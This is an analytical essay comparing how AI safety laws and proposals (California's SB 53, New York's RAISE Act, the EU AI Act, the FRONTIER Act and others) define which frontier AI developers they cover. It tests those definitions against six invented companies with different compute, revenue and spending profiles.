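A duty that begins at a threshold gives companies some reason to stay below it, as many French firms appear to have done by keeping their headcount, or at least the headcount on their tax returns, at 49. The incentive is weak for most AI developers. A company with $500 million in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin needs another $15 million in sales to cover $3 million in compliance costs. If its revenue is doubling every year, it will grow by that amount in about 16 days.

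The threshold matters more to a company that has stopped growing quickly. A developer with steady revenue of $495 million might decline a $10 million contract because the $2 million profit would not cover the new compliance costs. It might also sell itself to a larger company that already has compliance staff. That sale would strengthen an established firm, even though the law had exempted the smaller one. SB 53's affiliate rule would then count the buyer's revenue together with the developer's.

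Legislators can make the jump in obligations at a threshold less abrupt by phasing in duties. France changed its rules in 2019 so that many obligations begin only after a firm has exceeded the employee threshold for five consecutive years. This gives a growing firm time to adjust, and a brief increase in staff no longer triggers those obligations. Five years would be far too long for AI, because a developer could produce several generations of models in that time.

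The FRONTIER Act's three tiers spread the costs over more steps, but each tier adds a threshold. A better approach would be to phase in the duties that cost the most and prevent the least harm, such as annual public reviews, and to require incident reports and protection against theft from the start. A developer preparing to train a dangerous model would then gain little by staying small.

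## The same developers under different definitions

Most coverage definitions for AI developers use the same few measurements, but they combine them differently and so cover different companies. Six invented developers make the differences easier to see:

- A technology giant earns $200 billion a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI in three years. Its largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train.
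- A research lab has no revenue. It has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it uses only internally.
- A startup earns $80 million a year from a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.
- A foreign lab earns $300 million a year and has published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- A software firm with $2 billion in yearly revenue has fine-tuned the foreign lab's model, adding 10^24 operations.
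- A translation company with $900 million in yearly revenue sells a model that it distilled from a much larger one. Training the smaller model took 8 × 10^24 operations.

We assume that all six have enough of a connection to California and New York for state law to apply, and that all except the research lab offer their models in Europe. Only the giant and the research lab have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

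### "And" tests, "or" tests and tiers

The giant, the research lab and the foreign lab exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, counting only the computing that each company did itself. The giant, the software firm and the translation company exceed a revenue threshold of $500 million. A law would cover only the giant if companies had to exceed both thresholds, and everyone except the startup if exceeding either was enough.

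An "and" test can't cover more developers than its narrowest condition does. It often covers fewer, because different developers may meet each condition. In this example, each threshold covers three of the six developers, but only one developer meets every threshold.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 so that developers in the top tier had to meet a $100 million revenue threshold as well as the existing compute threshold. The purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Before that amendment, the research lab and the foreign lab would both have been large developers. The $100 million threshold would have removed the research lab, and the increase to $500 million two months later would have removed the foreign lab. Neither company closely resembles a smaller startup, since one has spent $3 billion and the other could pay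 for a training run that costs about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour.

A simple "or" test would cover too many companies, including a supermarket chain that had never trained a model, so drafters usually combine it with a compute threshold that every covered developer must meet. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, for example, covers a developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

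The grouping of these conditions matters as much as the amounts. A drafter's edit, or even a misplaced indent, could make the bill cover any company that either passed both the compute and revenue thresholds or spent more than $1 billion on research. A company with only small models would then be covered if its research budget were large enough, as it would be under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute.

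Tiers replace one large increase in duties with several smaller ones, so it matters less which side of a boundary a company falls on. In California, the research lab and the foreign lab fall outside the top tier but still have to report critical incidents. In the July FRONTIER Act, each higher tier includes the duties of the tiers below it, and the power to issue emergency orders applies to every tier. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The research lab could receive such an order even though it doesn't have to undergo an audit.

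*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, observed that nearly every developer was either "large" or not covered. The draft's lower tier was for frontier developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, and few companies of that size can pay for 10^26 operations. Of the six developers, only the foreign lab would clearly have been in that tier. The three state laws set no revenue condition for their lower tiers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so those tiers also include the research lab.

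### The six developers compared

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act of July 2026 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology giant | Top tier | Covered | Systemic-risk tier | Very large tier | Covered |
| Research lab, no revenue | Lower tier | Covered | Probably not covered until release | Lowest tier | Depends on yearly spending |
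| Startup | Not covered | Not covered | Systemic-risk tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign lab | Lower tier | Covered | Systemic-risk tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Software firm | Top tier or not covered | Not covered | Not covered as a model provider | Lowest tier or not covered | Unclear |
| Translation company | Not covered | Not covered | Basic tier, unless designated | Not covered | Not covered |

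The three American legislative texts clearly cover the same three companies because all start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company's finances mainly determine how much it has to do. The EU's lower threshold brings in the startup and the translation company, but probably not the research lab, because the lab has not put a model on the market.

### SB 53

SB 53 is most likely to miss dangers from powerful models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. At Epoch AI's best guess for how fast training efficiency improves, a new run of 4 × 10^25 operations, like the startup's, would match today's 10^26 results after a wait of about five months. For a run of 8 × 10^24, the wait would be about 13 months. If efficiency only doubled each year, the waits would be about 16 months and more than three and a half years. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one as the translation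 company's does, could shorten them.

The gap in coverage is smaller in practice for the research lab. It has to report a loss of control over its model that causes death or bodily injury, although it faces no fine if it fails to do so.

Of these developers, the software firm is the most likely to bear a needless burden under SB 53, but only if the law counts the original model's compute as well as the firm's own. With $2 billion in revenue, the firm would then be in the top tier and have to publish what Brookings describes as a company-wide safety and risk management plan, because its fine-tuning added half a percent to the compute of another company's training run. If compliance cost $3 million a year, that would be more than twice the $1.4 million the firm spent on fine-tuning.

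### The July FRONTIER Act

The narrower reading of SB 53 depends on the phrase "the person has used", which the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives omits. The bill covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and it includes the original training run in the count. The software firm would therefore have a weaker argument that the foreign lab's computing does not count. But because the firm spends far less than $1 billion on AI, it would fall in the lowest tier, so losing the argument would burden it less than in California.

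A capable model below 10^26 operations is also the danger the FRONTIER Act is most likely to miss. The consequences are worse than in California because such a model would escape the bill's emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work only on a "frontier model". If the translation company's model turned out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not use that power to stop its sale. The official in charge of the thresholds could not lower them to fix this.

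The bill would probably burden some large companies needlessly because they spend heavily on other kinds of AI. The $10 billion threshold counts spending on all AI development, not just frontier models, and the bill takes its definition of AI from a broad 2020 statute. A carmaker that had spent $10 billion on self-driving software in three years and trained one mediocre frontier model for its dashboards would be in the very large tier and would need a licensed assessor to continuously review its safety practices. The company could afford the assessor, but the assessor's time might be more useful elsewhere.

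The bill's public registry would start at the large tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, welcomed the registry as a way to see who is operating at frontier scale. But the registry would not list the research lab, even though its model took more computing than the foreign lab's and its owners are probably harder for outsiders to identify.

### The original RAISE Act

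The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 is the only one of the five that gives the giant, the research lab and the foreign lab the same status. All three have spent more than $100 million on the computation for a frontier model, and that version had no revenue condition or lower tier.

The software firm has spent only $1.4 million on training, so it is clearly outside the act whichever company's compute the law counts. An underrated advantage of measuring a developer's own spending on training is that it makes the dispute over fine-tuning irrelevant to companies that make small changes to large models.

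Distilled models were the danger the act was most likely to miss, even though it had a clause for them. The translation company's training run cost about $11 million, above the clause's $5 million minimum. But the company's total spending is far below the $100 million that the act also required for coverage.

The definition would have been most likely to impose needless obligations in later years. Because past spending never dropped out of the total, a foreign lab that stopped training models in 2027 would still count as a large developer in 2032, when its old model might be weaker than free software on a phone.

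RAISE's coverage of the research lab also achieved less than the table suggests. Whistleblower protections are common in frontier AI frameworks, but RAISE had none, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. An employee who wanted to warn officials about the lab's internal model would have been better protected in California, even though the lab is only in the lower tier there.

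### The EU AI Act

Of the five sets of rules, the EU's cover the most smaller models but leave a gap among the largest ones. The danger they are most likely to miss comes from the research lab's internal model, which is the second-largest in the example and could be stolen or escape the lab's control without ever reaching a customer.

The startup probably wastes the most effort. Its model exceeds the presumption threshold of 10^25 operations, so it must notify the European Commission and carry out the duties for systemic risk, even if the model is well behind the leading models and the startup is contesting the classification. The expense would be a much greater burden for a company with $80 million in revenue than for the giant.

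The translation company's duties depend on whether the Commission counts the computation used to generate its synthetic training data. Its own training run is below 10^25 operations, so on that basis it has only the basic duties of a general-purpose model provider. If the larger model has 400 billion active parameters and generated 3 trillion tokens of training text for the smaller one, generating that text took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. Counting those operations, as the act's recital on synthetic data suggests, would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^25 and put the company in the systemic-risk tier.

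If the Commission did not count the generated text, it could still designate the model after finding evidence of unusual ability. None of the American texts in the table provides a similar way to cover a particular model below the threshold.

### Anthropic's and ARI's proposals

Anthropic's framework has a single class of covered developers, so a company outside it has no duties, not even incident reporting. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies the framework would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. The test as written may also cover Huawei, which has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and probably spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

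Of the developers the framework misses, the foreign lab is the most likely to be dangerous. Its model used 20 times the compute required for coverage, but the lab earns only $300 million and spends less than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic's earlier paper, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), gave examples of possible thresholds, including yearly revenue of about $100 million, which would have brought the lab closer to coverage.

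The 2025 examples also included yearly spending of about $1 billion on research and development or on capital, which normally includes chips and data centers. The 2026 test mentions only research and development. If the research lab spent half of its $3 billion on chips that it records as capital, its research spending might average only $500 million a year, well below the threshold. If all $3 billion counts, the lab falls within the test because it spent more than $1 billion in at least one of the three years, unless it spent exactly $1 billion in each.

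The software firm is covered only if the foreign lab's compute counts and more than a quarter of the firm's revenue comes from AI. The framework does not define either condition in detail, which is normal for a policy proposal, but a statute would need to be more specific.

The framework could waste effort on a developer like the translation company. Another 2.1 × 10^24 operations, costing about $3 million, would bring its model above 10^25. If most of its revenue came from AI, the company would then go from having no duties to needing a safety framework, a risk report every six months and an independent evaluator. These duties would be worthwhile for a dangerous model but excessive for one that only translates contracts well. The proposal does include a yearly review of the coverage criteria and suggests that a capability threshold might eventually be appropriate.

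Covered developers would also have to watch for unauthorized attempts to distill their models, and would have a channel for reporting them to the government. Officials might then hear about the translation company from the developer of the larger model. This would not help if the company had permission to distill the larger model, or if that model was open.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a different combination in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. A developer is covered if it has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year, whatever its revenue. This test covers the giant, and also the research lab and the foreign lab as long as they keep spending enough on training. It does not cover the software firm, even if the law counts the original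 model's compute.

ARI's one-year period avoids the original RAISE Act's permanent coverage but may end coverage too soon. If the foreign lab spent only $50 million on training in the year after publishing its model, it would no longer be covered while thousands of people were still running the model. Among developers above 10^26 operations, this is probably the danger the proposal is most likely to miss. The lab could not recall the weights anyway, but it could still report incidents that users told it about.

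Under ARI's test, the developer most likely to be burdened needlessly would be one that spent heavily on a disappointing model, because government examiners would inspect its safety practices from the outset. ARI calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and would require the regulator to adjust the threshold at fixed intervals, then adopt a capability-based definition once a workable one exists.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

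The two newest federal proposals would impose much heavier duties than SB 53, so covering the wrong developers would matter more. Targeted News Service reports that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI discussion draft on December 2, 2026, and that Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day as a measure for "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

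The sources cited here don't establish which developers the bills cover. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the press release for the earlier SAFE AI outline, refers to "frontier labs" without giving a threshold. Hashim and colleagues compare both bills with the revised FRONTIER Act but report no compute, revenue or spending test for any of them. The table therefore omits both bills, and its column for the July FRONTIER text may not match Trahan's revision.

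MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If it used a threshold of 10^25 operations and no financial condition, the startup would need that approval. If the startup's revenue were doubling every year and waiting for approval stopped its growth for three months, the delay would cost it about $17 million in revenue over the following year, almost a third of what it spent on training. At a threshold of 10^26, the startup would be exempt and the foreign lab would need approval, though the lab could publish its weights abroad without it.

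The research lab could avoid a duty that begins at release by keeping its model private. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would also test models before internal use. If the draft's definition included a revenue condition, however, this requirement would not cover the kind of lab for which it matters most. A requirement to admit American officials would be hard to enforce against the foreign lab under any definition.

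SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This makes the fine-tuning dispute more important, because a person harmed by the software firm's product would need to know whether the firm, the foreign lab or both count as the developer. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at passage would take about 3 × 10^24 by then, less than the translation company used.

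Even a poor statutory test would give companies more certainty than current federal practice. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The startup cannot work out whether it meets such criteria. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalizing the administration's approach.

### SB 53's first year

Little public evidence emerged in SB 53's first year about which developers consider themselves covered. Anthropic gave the clearest sign that it does by publishing a compliance framework in December 2025, just before the act's main duties took effect. The company wrote that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning their voluntary safety practices.

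Other companies' safety policies are harder to interpret because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had published theirs before the act applied. A published policy therefore does not show that a company's lawyers think the law requires one. The summaries of risks from internal use would be better evidence, but large developers send those to the Office of Emergency Services, and California has no public register of covered companies.

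There appears to be no public count of companies that have declared themselves frontier developers, and outside estimates can only suggest the number. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, put models from two companies, xAI and Anthropic, above 10^26 operations. If David Sacks's figure of about 10^27 for the leading models in November 2026 is roughly right, the other leading American developers have probably passed the threshold too. A reasonable guess is that around five companies meet the definition of a large frontier developer, though they may not all have accepted that it applies to them.

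Even the policy question of whom to cover remains open. More than ten months after the main duties took effect, Singer and colleagues still listed it among the choices that California makes at the start of implementation.

The missing information matters least for companies like the technology giant, which would be covered on any reading. It matters more for the research lab and the foreign lab, neither of which faces fines under SB 53. The research lab also does not have to publish anything until it releases a model. If several such developers existed and had no incidents to report, the public record would look the same as if no such developers existed.

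New York's public list of large frontier developers should provide better evidence after the amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The giant would have to file, but the research lab and the foreign lab would not, because the filing duty applies only to the top tier. Filings from software companies that fine-tune large open-weight models may be the most informative, since each would show that the company's lawyers had counted another company's compute.
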